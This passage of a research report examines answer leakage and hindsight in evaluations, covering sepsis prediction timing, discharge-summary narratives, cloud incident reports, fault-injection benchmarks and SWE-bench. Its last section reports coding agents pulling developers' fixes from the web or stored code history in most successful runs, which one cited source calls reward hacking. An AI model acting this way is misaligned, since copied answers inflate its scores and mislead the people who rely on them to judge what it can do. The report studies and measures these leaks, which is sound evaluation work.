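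Two newer benchmarks, AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++, were designed to avoid this, but some of their evidence pages have no recorded publication date. Pages that don't come from fact-checkers can also help a model unfairly. Lu and Setiawan use the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as an example. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the possibility of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A model that reads pages from 2021 has information that a fact-checker in April 2020 could not have had.

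Lu and Setiawan recovered publication dates from the pages themselves. In AVeriTeC, each piece of evidence is a short answer with a source. Lu and Setiawan examined 5,565 of these answers and found a reliable date for 2,232, of which 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. In QuanTemp++ the share was 4.1%. These are rates per piece of evidence, and a later page may have nothing to do with the verdict. The AVeriTeC rate also leaves out the 60% of answers without a reliable date, which may be older or newer on average than the dated ones.

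Adding evidence from after the claim raised a language model's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 78.2% to 84.4%. But without this later evidence, more than half of the claims in the comparison had no evidence at all, so part of the gain comes from having more evidence to work with. Lu and Setiawan attribute 3.1 percentage points, about half the gain, to hindsight itself. On QuanTemp++, where little of the evidence came from after the claim, the difference was negligible.

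### Why most leaky models fail once in use

Leaked answers can be common in research data but rarer in deployed systems, because the leaked field is usually empty when the system needs it. Suppose a hospital installed the model that predicts death from diagnostic codes alone. On the second day of a stay, no patient has codes from that stay yet, so the model would give the same risk to patients who will die and patients who will recover. Its AUROC would fall from 0.97 to 0.5. The hospital could supply codes from earlier stays, but those can't include brain death.

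Without the leaked field, a model can still use its other inputs, though they may not help much. When Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues left mechanical ventilation out of their COVID-19 model, precision (the share of flagged patients who actually have the outcome) fell from 0.49 to 0.17. A model trained with the leaked field and then used without it could do even worse, because its training did little to make it use weaker evidence.

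The hospital might not notice the failure if it checks the model by rerunning it on completed records six months later. That would put the codes back into the input, and the model would look as accurate as it did in the original study. To see how the model performed in use, the hospital would need the scores it produced at the time. Ramadan and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use only data already stored in the record when the prediction was due.

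Some leaky models still score well in use because doctors' orders are already in the record when the model runs. The sepsis evaluations show how much a model's accuracy can depend on those orders.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scans patient records for signs of sepsis. One of the most common programs comes from Epic Systems, which also makes the record software. The first version, released in 2018, uses inputs that include antibiotics to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it updates throughout the stay.

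Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much the model's accuracy depended on timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each stay and calculated the AUROC with three cut-off points.

The model's AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge and 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores from after staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Any of these orders can be a sign that staff suspect sepsis. Across the same three sets of scores, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught at the hospital's alert threshold fell from 79% to 38% and then to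 20%.

The formal criteria are a poor marker of when a warning would help. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the University of Michigan's own account of the research, concludes that a prediction is unlikely to make a difference once clinicians suspect sepsis.

The fall to 0.47 may not be due entirely to the model's reliance on doctors' orders. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less information about the patient. And because the researchers used each patient's highest score, a patient with sepsis whose orders came within a few hours had fewer chances to reach a high score than a patient without sepsis who stayed for days. This could help explain a result below 0.5. The result also depended on which order set the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 before the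 first blood culture and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. That difference is hard to interpret because staff ordered blood cultures in 72% of sepsis cases and fluids in only 29%.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same timing problem in the model's alerts. The study covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes. The model issued an alert at some point in 2,253 (41%) of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

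Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, a drop of no more than 0.03 at any site. The first version, still running in the background on the same patients, did worse at both points. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on staff having acted first.

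Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got a more mixed result from the same version. They ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they kept only the scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate test.

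| Evaluation | Version | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First | 0.62 | 0.47 (any of four types) |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 (any of three types) |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | Second | 0.89 | 0.75 (lactate test only) |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The stable results for cultures and antibiotics are also less reassuring than they look, because the study's Sepsis-3 clock starts at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever comes first. The main evaluation had therefore already left out most of the scores that the stricter test was meant to remove from sepsis cases. The lactate test does not start the clock, so it is the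 more informative check. However, the fall of 0.14 may reflect a change in the mix of patients as well as leakage, because a second accuracy measure, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, went up from 0.24 to 0.38.

Comparisons between the studies are also rough because Kamran and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis from the one used in the other two rows. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version. The 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnostic codes.

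The label also leaks, because it depends on what staff do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If staff miss a case and don't treat it, the evaluation records no sepsis and counts a correct alert as a false alarm. These studies can show whether the model warns earlier than staff act, but not whether it finds patients whom staff would have missed. An alert might also prompt the orders that later define the case as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff.

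### No rate for deployed systems

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. None of the researchers above measured what share of deployed AI systems receives leaked answers, and Ramadan and colleagues say they could not estimate the rate even for research on private hospital data.

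Measuring how often answers leak in systems in use would require a list of those systems, the time at which each input became available, and the scores each system produced at the time. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals often install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, so many may never have looked at the timing. The sepsis results do not carry over to emergency triage, incident management or legal work, and this report has no comparable evaluation for those fields. An incident tool that rereads a ticket every few minutes might output the right cause only after the engineer has typed it in. Its owner could check by saving each prediction with its time and comparing that to when the engineer entered the cause.

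## Case narratives written after the outcome was known

A writer who knows how a case ended can reveal the outcome without stating it. This makes a narrative harder to clean than a record with a discharge code, which researchers can delete, or a web page, whose date they can check.

The fourth version of the shop's ticket, which never states the cause, is an example. The engineer could have looked up each of its three telling facts at 02:20: six servers had failed at once, they responded normally to a network check, and there had been no recent release. But the engineer might also have been looking at a disk warning from the previous evening, a marketing email that had just doubled the traffic and a customer's complaint about slow pages, with no way to tell which mattered. Someone who already knew about the certificate could leave out everything except the three facts that point to it.

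### How knowing the outcome shapes a text

A writer with hindsight can steer a reader by choosing which facts to include, how to order them and how to word them. The wording is the easiest to spot. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the passages in news stories that bias readers, lists phrases such as "it was always clear that" as signs of hindsight. A subtler sign it lists is that the writer cites early warnings but ignores how uncertain people were at the time. A search for phrases won't catch this, because every warning may be genuine. To notice the problem, a reader would need to see the warnings that came to nothing, which the writer has left out.

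Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, confirmed that people judge an outcome to have been more likely when they know that it happened. Their participants gave lower estimates when they had to judge from the point of view before the outcome was known, so a writer who tries to ignore the outcome may partly succeed. But estimating a probability is simpler than writing up a case, where the writer has to decide which symptoms to mention.

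An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much the selection and order of facts matter. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) had a model diagnose patients under different conditions. In one, the model asked for facts about the patient one at a time, without knowing the answers in advance. In another, it read the completed case, without the correct diagnosis, and listed the most useful facts in order of importance. A fresh run of the model then diagnosed the patient from those facts.

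The main test used GPT-5.5 on 181 cases. The model was right 33.1% of the time after three requests for facts and 73.5% of the time when given three facts picked in hindsight. Even one fact picked in hindsight resulted in higher accuracy (55.8%) than twelve requests (52.5%). Some requests produced nothing new, so three requests yielded about two facts on average. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts, accuracy was still higher with facts picked in hindsight (63.0%) than with requested facts (33.1%).

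Ling also measured the effects of choosing and ordering facts separately in 100 cases, using a summary score for diagnostic performance. Putting the requested facts in a better order raised the score from 34.3% to 43.7%. Replacing them with facts picked in hindsight raised it further to 70.3%, a gain nearly three times as large.

These figures don't apply directly to medical narratives. Ling wanted to know why models ask poor questions, and included only cases the model could solve from the complete record. The model was also picking facts to make the diagnosis easy, while a doctor who writes a discharge summary has other aims, such as telling the next doctor what to watch for. But unlike the model in Ling's experiment, the doctor knows the diagnosis.

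### The same patients described four ways

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in real hospital records with an audit called HINDAUDIT. It compares the case narratives that benchmark makers take from discharge summaries with the information the hospital had when the patient arrived. The audit covers 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC, one per patient, in the 50 most common diagnostic groups. The team left out injuries, mental disorders, transfers and cases in which the diagnosis seemed to be known before admission.

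They prepared four versions of each case. Four open language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) then read one version at a time and chose the most likely of the 50 groups.

| Version of the case | Contents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint only | Sex and the main complaint | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time record | Sex, complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency from the triage desk, plus allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
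| Benchmark-style summary | A short account of the illness before admission, which a language model wrote from the hospital record | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | The story of the illness as the doctor told it in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The comparison covers the 1,053 test cases that had both a triage record and a usable summary. A program that always named the most common group would have been right less than 3% of the time, so the complaint alone is informative. But the benchmark-style summary added about 14 percentage points to the accuracy achieved with the presentation-time record, and the discharge history added about 20.

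Zhu and colleagues wrote the summaries with the published instruction from DiagGym, a simulated environment for training diagnostic agents, and applied DiagGym's rule of rejecting any summary that stated the diagnosis. The rule removed 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of the rest still contained a word for the diagnosis.

The team deleted diagnosis terms from all four versions to test whether these words explained the gaps. They deleted the terms instead of replacing them with placeholders because a placeholder can itself become a clue. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on every version, so the gaps stayed about the same, at 14.8 and 20.3 points.

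They also trained a simple text classifier on the summaries. Even after they deleted words for diagnoses, tests, treatments, the hospital stay and medical history, it was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a classifier that read only the complaint.

The words that helped the classifier most were largely descriptions of symptoms. "Melena", meaning black, tarry stools, pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" pointed to a blocked intestine, presumably because doctors who suspect a blockage ask whether the patient is passing gas. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman. Her triage record lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of osteoarthritis. The summary of the same stay mentions two days of black stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. A reader with some medical knowledge would think of bleeding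 at once, although the summary never names it.

A scan for explicit wording can therefore catch only part of the problem. One such scan checked the narratives produced by *Note2Narr*, a system that expands counsellors' brief notes about students into full narratives. It found no label codes. In 14 of 224 students' records (6.25%), a severity term appeared close to a term for one of the student's true conditions, as in "moderate depression", and 47 records (21%) contained diagnostic phrases such as "diagnosed with". These checks are useful, but they would not flag the case of the woman with black stools.

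### How firm the result is

Zhu and colleagues found the gaps while exploring the data, after their planned tests had failed, and a pattern found this way can be a fluke. Before running a repeat test on a fresh set of patients, they therefore wrote down that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. On 1,091 such patients, the gaps were 11.1 points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history. This shows that the result wasn't peculiar to the first test set, but it may not hold elsewhere, because the new patients came from the same hospital and the same original sample.

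The format of the text explains little of the gap. When a model rewrote the presentation-time record as a narrative, average accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect, reducing one Qwen model's gap from 14.9 to 10.0 points on the summary and from 20.7 to 7.1 on the discharge history. A fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed larger gaps than any of the other four. All the models were fairly small and could run on the team's own machines, so the results may not hold for much stronger commercial models.

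### Why the gap is an upper bound on hindsight

It would be wrong to say that hindsight made these cases 14 or 20 points easier. When a patient arrives, a doctor asks when the pain began, what makes it worse and what medicines the patient takes. MIMIC has no note from that conversation, so Zhu and colleagues could not include it in the presentation-time record. The discharge summary contains much of the same information, because the doctor who writes it has the earlier notes. The gap therefore has two parts:

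gap = effect of hindsight + effect of what a doctor could have learned at the bedside

If the woman with black stools mentioned them on arrival, they count as bedside information. If a doctor asked about them only after finding the bleeding, or included them in the summary only because of it, they count toward the effect of hindsight. The data can't separate the two. Bedside information should help a diagnosis on average, so its share of the gap should be at least zero, and the effect of hindsight can be no larger than the whole gap.

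The second part could be large. The triage record contains very little information, and its vital signs and the patient's earlier history together added only 0.2 points over the complaint alone. The record also has no checked list of the patient's medicines and no details of their social circumstances.

On the other hand, the design may understate the gap, because the past illnesses in the presentation-time record also come from the discharge summary. Of these records, 32% name a diagnosis term. Some of these terms are long-standing conditions that the hospital would have known about, but others may reflect hindsight, which would make the baseline too easy. The effect is probably slight, given how little the extra history helped.

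Results for individual diagnoses are also inconclusive. The summaries helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure: 48 points for a blocked intestine, 45 for an abdominal hernia and 34 for a stroke caused by a clot. One would expect this if the writers had used the scan result to decide what to mention. But a patient with a blocked intestine may also describe distinctive symptoms, which a triage nurse shortens to "abdominal pain". The summaries gave no advantage for headache or for nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is nearly the same as the diagnosis. Each figure is based on 10 to 31 patients.

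*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that clinicians' judgement shapes the recorded outcome, which serves as the label, as well as the inputs. If the doctors on a ward made the wrong diagnosis, the discharge summary and the diagnostic code are likely to contain the same mistake. A model that follows the summary would be marked correct for repeating it.

### Models that can order examinations

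Answering after reading one text is an unrealistic test of diagnosis, so Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent could order up to eight examinations, such as blood panels or a scan, and received the patient's real results. On average, the agents were right 30.7% of the time when they started from the presentation-time record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

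The gap is about half as wide as it was without examinations. The four models averaged in the table were also among the six agents. With examinations, their average rose from 25.4% to 30.8% on the presentation-time record but fell slightly on the summaries, from 39.7% to 38.3%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different instructions, but examinations seem to have narrowed the gap by helping only when the opening text left the diagnosis open. That is a problem for a benchmark meant to test how well an agent investigates.

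Moving from the summary to the presentation-time record hardly changed the ranking of the six agents. Only one of the 15 pairs switched order, Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. A hospital could have used either text to pick the best of these six, but the choice of text would have mattered for estimating how often that agent would be right. The agents differed a good deal in size, however, and the ranking of closely matched agents might be less stable.

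### The suspicion that failed its tests

An agent in a benchmark often orders a test that the real patient never had, and the benchmark then uses another language model, the simulator, to make up a result. Many simulators are given the final diagnosis, and the team had initially worried that they were likely to produce results that pointed to it.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise diagnoses from real laboratory results and then applied them to simulated ones. They registered each hypothesis and the rule for judging it before the run, and all five tests of the simulators failed. Telling a simulator the diagnosis made its results at most 1.4 points more revealing, and simulated results were never more revealing than real ones. Simulators that worked from a written prompt kept 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real results, depending on the model and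 the classifier, while simulators trained on patient data kept 70% to 84%.

One of the five tests used an agent rather than a classifier, and its result is weak evidence. The agent was right 20.7% of the time with real laboratory results and 19.6% of the time with none, so a leak in those results would hardly have changed its accuracy. The team later tested a stronger agent, which did use the results, on 175 cases of conditions that blood and urine tests usually reveal. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when the simulator had the full file than when the simulator knew only the patient's sex and complaint.

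A possible reason is that the simulator with the full file made patients more typical. When a real patient had a normal result that was unusual for the diagnosis, this simulator changed it to the expected abnormal result 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the simulator with less information. The team chose this analysis after seeing the main results and treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The simulator tests cover only laboratory values. A made-up scan report leaves more room for clues to the diagnosis because it is written in prose.

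A sixth registered test, of whether the summaries revealed more than the complaint, failed for a technical reason. A classifier given the summaries was right 49.1% of the time, against 35.7% for one given the complaint. But Zhu and colleagues had chosen in advance to compare the average probability that each classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. The summary classifier was much less confident, and the difference on that measure was close to zero. The team reported the test as failed, as their rules required.

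### Treatments that give away rare diseases

In the emergency cases, deleting treatment words changed the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. Many common treatments, such as fluids and painkillers, are used for dozens of diagnoses. Treatments for rare diseases can be much more specific. For example, a mention of agalsidase infusions practically reveals a diagnosis of Fabry disease, because doctors use that enzyme for little else.

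Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Yang and colleagues (2026), which showed that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in clinical narratives. A filter for disease names would also miss this clue, though a list of treatments specific to each disease could catch many cases. There is no such list for the symptom words in the emergency summaries, since "black stools" may be exactly what the patient said on arrival.

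A published case can also reveal the answer through the reference material a system consults, even if the patient's description contains no hindsight. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) studied programs that rank possible rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a database. Curators build that database partly from published case reports, and sometimes one of those reports describes the patient in the test. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the clues that came from the patient's own report while keeping the patient's description and the database release the same. Other changes, such as removing evidence for competing diseases, did not produce the same fall.

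### Models that see what happened next

In a discharge narrative, hindsight is hidden in the choice and wording of facts. In some evaluations, the model is openly given later events: it receives the whole record and has to say what the right decision would have been on the second day. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied this form of hindsight, which occurs in the model's own judgement. Ling cites their work and Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study of people as evidence that knowing the outcome or later events can change judgements.

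*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks that show a model the full record and then grade its decision at an earlier point. It separately checks the model's stated reasons against the evidence available at the time. This check can distinguish facts the model made up from true facts it took from later in the record. Its count is a lower bound because it misses cases where later evidence, such as a scan, influences the answer but the model doesn't mention it. HINDAUDIT has the opposite limitation, since its gap includes legitimate information as well as hindsight.

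Attaching a time to every fact is only a partial remedy. Noroozizadeh, Kumar and Weiss use language models to turn case reports into lists of findings with times, then have other models forecast from those lists. A researcher can remove later facts by cutting the list off at the moment of prediction, but the early findings that remain are still the ones the author thought worth mentioning when writing up the finished case.

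Notes that staff write during a hospital stay largely avoid the selection problem, but they can also refer to later events. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that filters based on date can miss wording about a coming discharge. Some of that wording is ordinary discharge planning, which the audit does not fully separate from leakage.

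### Incident reports written before and after the diagnosis

Cloud companies have the kind of early record that MIMIC lacks. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) studied more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Engineers often update an incident's description as they investigate, so the researchers gave the models only the title and summary from the initial report and asked for the root cause. They say they did this to prevent leakage.

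An early summary can still contain strong clues to the cause. In one published example, a customer can't attach a virtual machine to a workspace. The customer mentions in the summary that the machine is inside a private network, that the workspace belongs to no such network, and that the error points to a public address. The recorded cause is that the service doesn't support attaching a private machine to a public workspace. The clues were there because the customer described the situation well, so clear clues in a finished file don't prove that someone edited the summary afterwards.

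The summary may also have been less informative than what the engineer saw. Ahmed and colleagues removed tables and images, which the models could not read, and acknowledge that these may have contained critical information. That could make the test harder than the real task.

*CloudIR-Bench* was meant to be a public dataset, so it could not use Microsoft's confidential records. It instead uses reviews that Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub published after outages, written by engineers who knew the cause. To approximate an early report, two annotators independently cut each summary back to what they judged the first report would have contained, removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They kept the original wording of the remaining sentences.

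The annotators agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 to 0.91 for the Microsoft and Google reviews and 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. But this shows only that two people who had read the whole review marked the same text. Although they could delete a sentence that named a faulty load balancer, they could not restore the false leads that the company's engineers had left out of the account, or reword a sentence that was precise because its writer knew the cause. If outage reviews resemble the emergency cases, much of what makes a retrospective text easier could remain after this kind of editing, but nobody has shown this for outage reviews.

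The two studies' scores can't be compared because the studies used different incidents, models and companies. Microsoft could run a better test with its own data. Its database tracks changes to an incident report from the first entry to the repair, so the same model could read the first and last versions of each summary. The difference in scores would still reflect both what the engineers discovered during the investigation and what they chose to emphasise once they knew the cause. But the baseline would be a real early report, which the emergency study lacked.

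### Accident and patient-safety reviews

*Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have often blamed hindsight bias when accident reports teach less than they could, because it leads investigators to underestimate how complex the situation was and how hard the outcome was to foresee. A model that learns to predict accidents from such reports may be given much clearer danger signs than the people involved had.

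The relevant research on such reviews has studied human readers. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors a case based on a real homicide investigation. The case came in three versions, which ended in a suicide, a homicide or no harm, and the groups discussed the care the patient had received beforehand. This design can show how an ending changes a reader's view of the same events, but not what the original investigator left out, because every group read an account that came from the same investigation.

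To measure the writer's contribution, researchers would need two accounts of the same event, one written before anyone knew the cause and one written after. Aviation would be a good source, since investigators often publish a preliminary report of the facts months before the final report gives a cause. Researchers could delete any explicit statement of the cause from the final report, then ask a model to name the cause from each report. Investigators keep gathering evidence between the two, so the final report would also need to be limited to facts they already had when they wrote the preliminary one.

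## Answers found in logs, alerts and code history

An agent can also find the answer outside the prompt, in any system it can access. Suppose an agent receives the shop's ticket three months after the outage and can look around the company's systems. It may find the order for a new certificate, or a later change to the code that renews certificates automatically. The payment servers also reveal the cause, because their current certificate became valid at 03:10 that night. All of this evidence would remain if the ticket were edited the way *CloudIR-Bench* edited outage reviews.

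### Faults that researchers cause on purpose

The causes of real outages can be hard to establish, so researchers often test diagnosis by breaking a working system themselves. They might cut a service off from the network or slow down a database, collect the monitoring data, and ask an agent what went wrong. Because they caused the fault, they know the correct answer. But the program they used to cause it can leave traces in the records the agent reads. For example, if a log line records the start of a network-delay test on the payment service, the agent can get both the fault and its location from that line.

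Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, combined eight public collections of faults into a benchmark of 90 cases. They removed the fault-injection tools' log lines and other signs that the tools had been running. They also told one of the agents they tested, OpenAI's Codex, not to use the network or try to identify the collection a case came from.

The cleaned cases kept the system's own messages, which can be just as explicit as the removed injection markers. In one case, a shopping-cart service logged that the inventory service had refused its connection 43 times before the fault period and 609 times during it. A model cited that line and correctly named the inventory service. On the availability view, the line is legitimate because an operator would see it during a real outage. One published agent follows fixed procedures and never sees such lines if the procedure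 it picks has no step for reading logs. Methods that let the model choose what to read named a correct component first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for published agents. All these scores come from cleaned cases, so they don't measure how much the injection markers would have helped.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built a similar test for systems made up of several AI agents. They introduced ten types of fault, such as a tool that returns an error or a safety check that lets a forbidden request through. The program that caused each fault recorded it in a separate file hidden from the diagnosing models. The researchers also removed any remaining markers and withheld the folder path, which included the fault type. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

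Such a low score suggests that no obvious marker remained. Still, the researchers added about 15 seconds whenever they slowed down a tool. A model trained on these cases could learn to treat a 15-second delay as the sign of this fault, which would be of little use on slow tools elsewhere. The models they tested had not been trained on these cases.

Past incidents from real systems have no injection markers, but their later history can reveal the cause. When Seegers and colleagues tested their system on 12 Volvo incidents, they withheld each fix and what came after it. They kept the earlier code history because one of their analyst agents searches recent changes for the one that introduced the fault.

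They treated the reporter's suspected cause differently, taking it out of the shared description and giving it to a single analyst, which had to look for evidence for and against it. In one incident, only that analyst produced a fully correct explanation, so deleting the suspected cause might have lost the answer. The whole system found the faulty file in 10 of the 12 incidents, and a single agent with the same model and tools found it in 8. There were too few incidents, and too many other differences between the two designs, for this comparison to show much about whether isolating the suspected cause helps.

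### Fixes written into the bug report

Much of the evidence on software repair comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark then tests the patch using tests from the developers' own fix.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked 251 successful patches by an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4. In 82 cases (32.67%), they found the solution in the issue report or the comments below it. One report about a mathematics library contained the exact code for the fix.

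Critics objected that the agent never saw the comments. *SWE-Bench+* states that models received them, but the makers of SWE-bench have said that entries on its leaderboard may not use them. If the agent followed that rule, a solution that appeared only in the comments did not leak. The paper doesn't divide the 82 cases by where the solution appeared, so the true share could be well below a third. At least one solution still leaked, though, because the code in the mathematics example was in the report itself.

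The paper's most striking figure, a fall in the agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%, needs more caution because leaks account for only part of it. The lower rate counts as failures the 82 leaked successes, 78 patches that the researchers judged to have passed only because the tests were weak, and 35 successes whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Counting only the leaked successes as failures would have left a success rate of 8.9%. At least one of the judgements about weak tests also looks wrong. The researchers rejected a patch for reversing a Python dictionary's keys instead of the dictionary, but the two operations produce the same sequence.

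Aleithan's (2025) master's thesis, also titled *SWE-Bench+*, repeats the claim about comments but revises the count to 57 patches with a leaked solution and 27 with a hint. The thesis also includes a masked control with another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o. The agent had solved 94 issues, and Aleithan judged that 64 of them gave away at least part of the solution. With that text removed, the agent still solved 39 of the 64.

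So the agent could do without the leaked text in most of these cases. The other 25 may not have failed for lack of it, since an agent can solve an issue once and fail it on the next try. Aleithan also removed some descriptions of how the program should behave, which a programmer would normally need. On the other hand, one of the masked reports still named the function that contained the bug. The agent solved a larger share of issues after losing a full solution (11 of 16) than after losing only hints (25 of 45). If anything, this suggests that full solutions were less useful to the model than hints, although Aleithan takes it as a sign that they were more useful.

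Ordinary bug reports contain clues too. According to *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), 63 of 199 benchmark issues (31.7%) named a file that the developers' fix changed, but so did 57 of 199 control issues (28.6%). A programmer working on a real issue would often have the same help. Filtering out these issues also made the test different in length, since the remaining benchmark issues were much shorter than the excluded ones (172 words against 328).

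### Fixes in the code history and on the web

Programmers record a project's changes in a shared history. A benchmark gives the agent the code from before the fix, but the history stored with it may include later changes, including the fix itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened first in SWE-bench and then in its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench team had tried to hide the later changes and wrongly believed it had succeeded.

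The finished patches gave little sign of copying. In a blog post from SWE-bench (2025), a member of the team compared submissions with the developers' fixes for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that programmers had screened. Submissions matched the developers' fix exactly on 6.7% of tasks on average, and none matched on more than 13%, excluding one outlier that seems to have been an upload error. Exact matching misses cases where an agent reads the fix and rewrites it, and it can also flag patches that weren't copied, because two programmers may independently write the same one-line correction.

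*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding product. An AI agent read the transcripts of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max, which is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditing agent did not know which runs had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs.

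In 57% of all runs, the model found the developers' fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. It took the fix from the project's stored history in only 9% of runs.

The test machine can also reveal that a fix exists. One task came from a 2019 bug report about jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it, so it started looking for the fix.

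Jain then repeated the tests in a sealed setup that replaced the history with a single snapshot and blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages. SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, got the same change.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open to sealed | SWE-bench Multilingual, open to sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% to 73.0% | 91.2% to 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% to 54.0% | 79.2% to 71.6% |
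| Opus 4.6 | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% to 76.1% |

For Opus 4.8 Max, the drop of 14 points is much smaller than one might expect from a model that retrieved 63% of its successes. With open access it solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and 63% of those is about 401. In the sealed setup it solved about 103 fewer. If all the losses were tasks on which it had retrieved the fix:

401 − 103 = 298

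By this estimate, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The estimate is rough because the sealed score comes from new runs, in which a model gains and loses some tasks by chance. Dan and colleagues report a similar result from counting individual tasks. A leading model copied the developers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (68%) with GitHub blocked.

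The model therefore often retrieved fixes it did not need. But a sealed setup does not stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training, and Dan and colleagues warn that the public fixes are older than the models they tested. Some of the tasks still solved after sealing may be cases of contamination.

The size of the drop also doesn't show how often a model looks up the fix. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 read the stored fix in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Jain closed off the history and the web. The two companies may have used different setups, or Opus 4.6 may mostly have looked up fixes that it could have written itself. The larger drops from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 therefore show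 that scores depend more on retrieval in the newer models, but they don't establish Jain's conclusion that retrieval is far more common in them.

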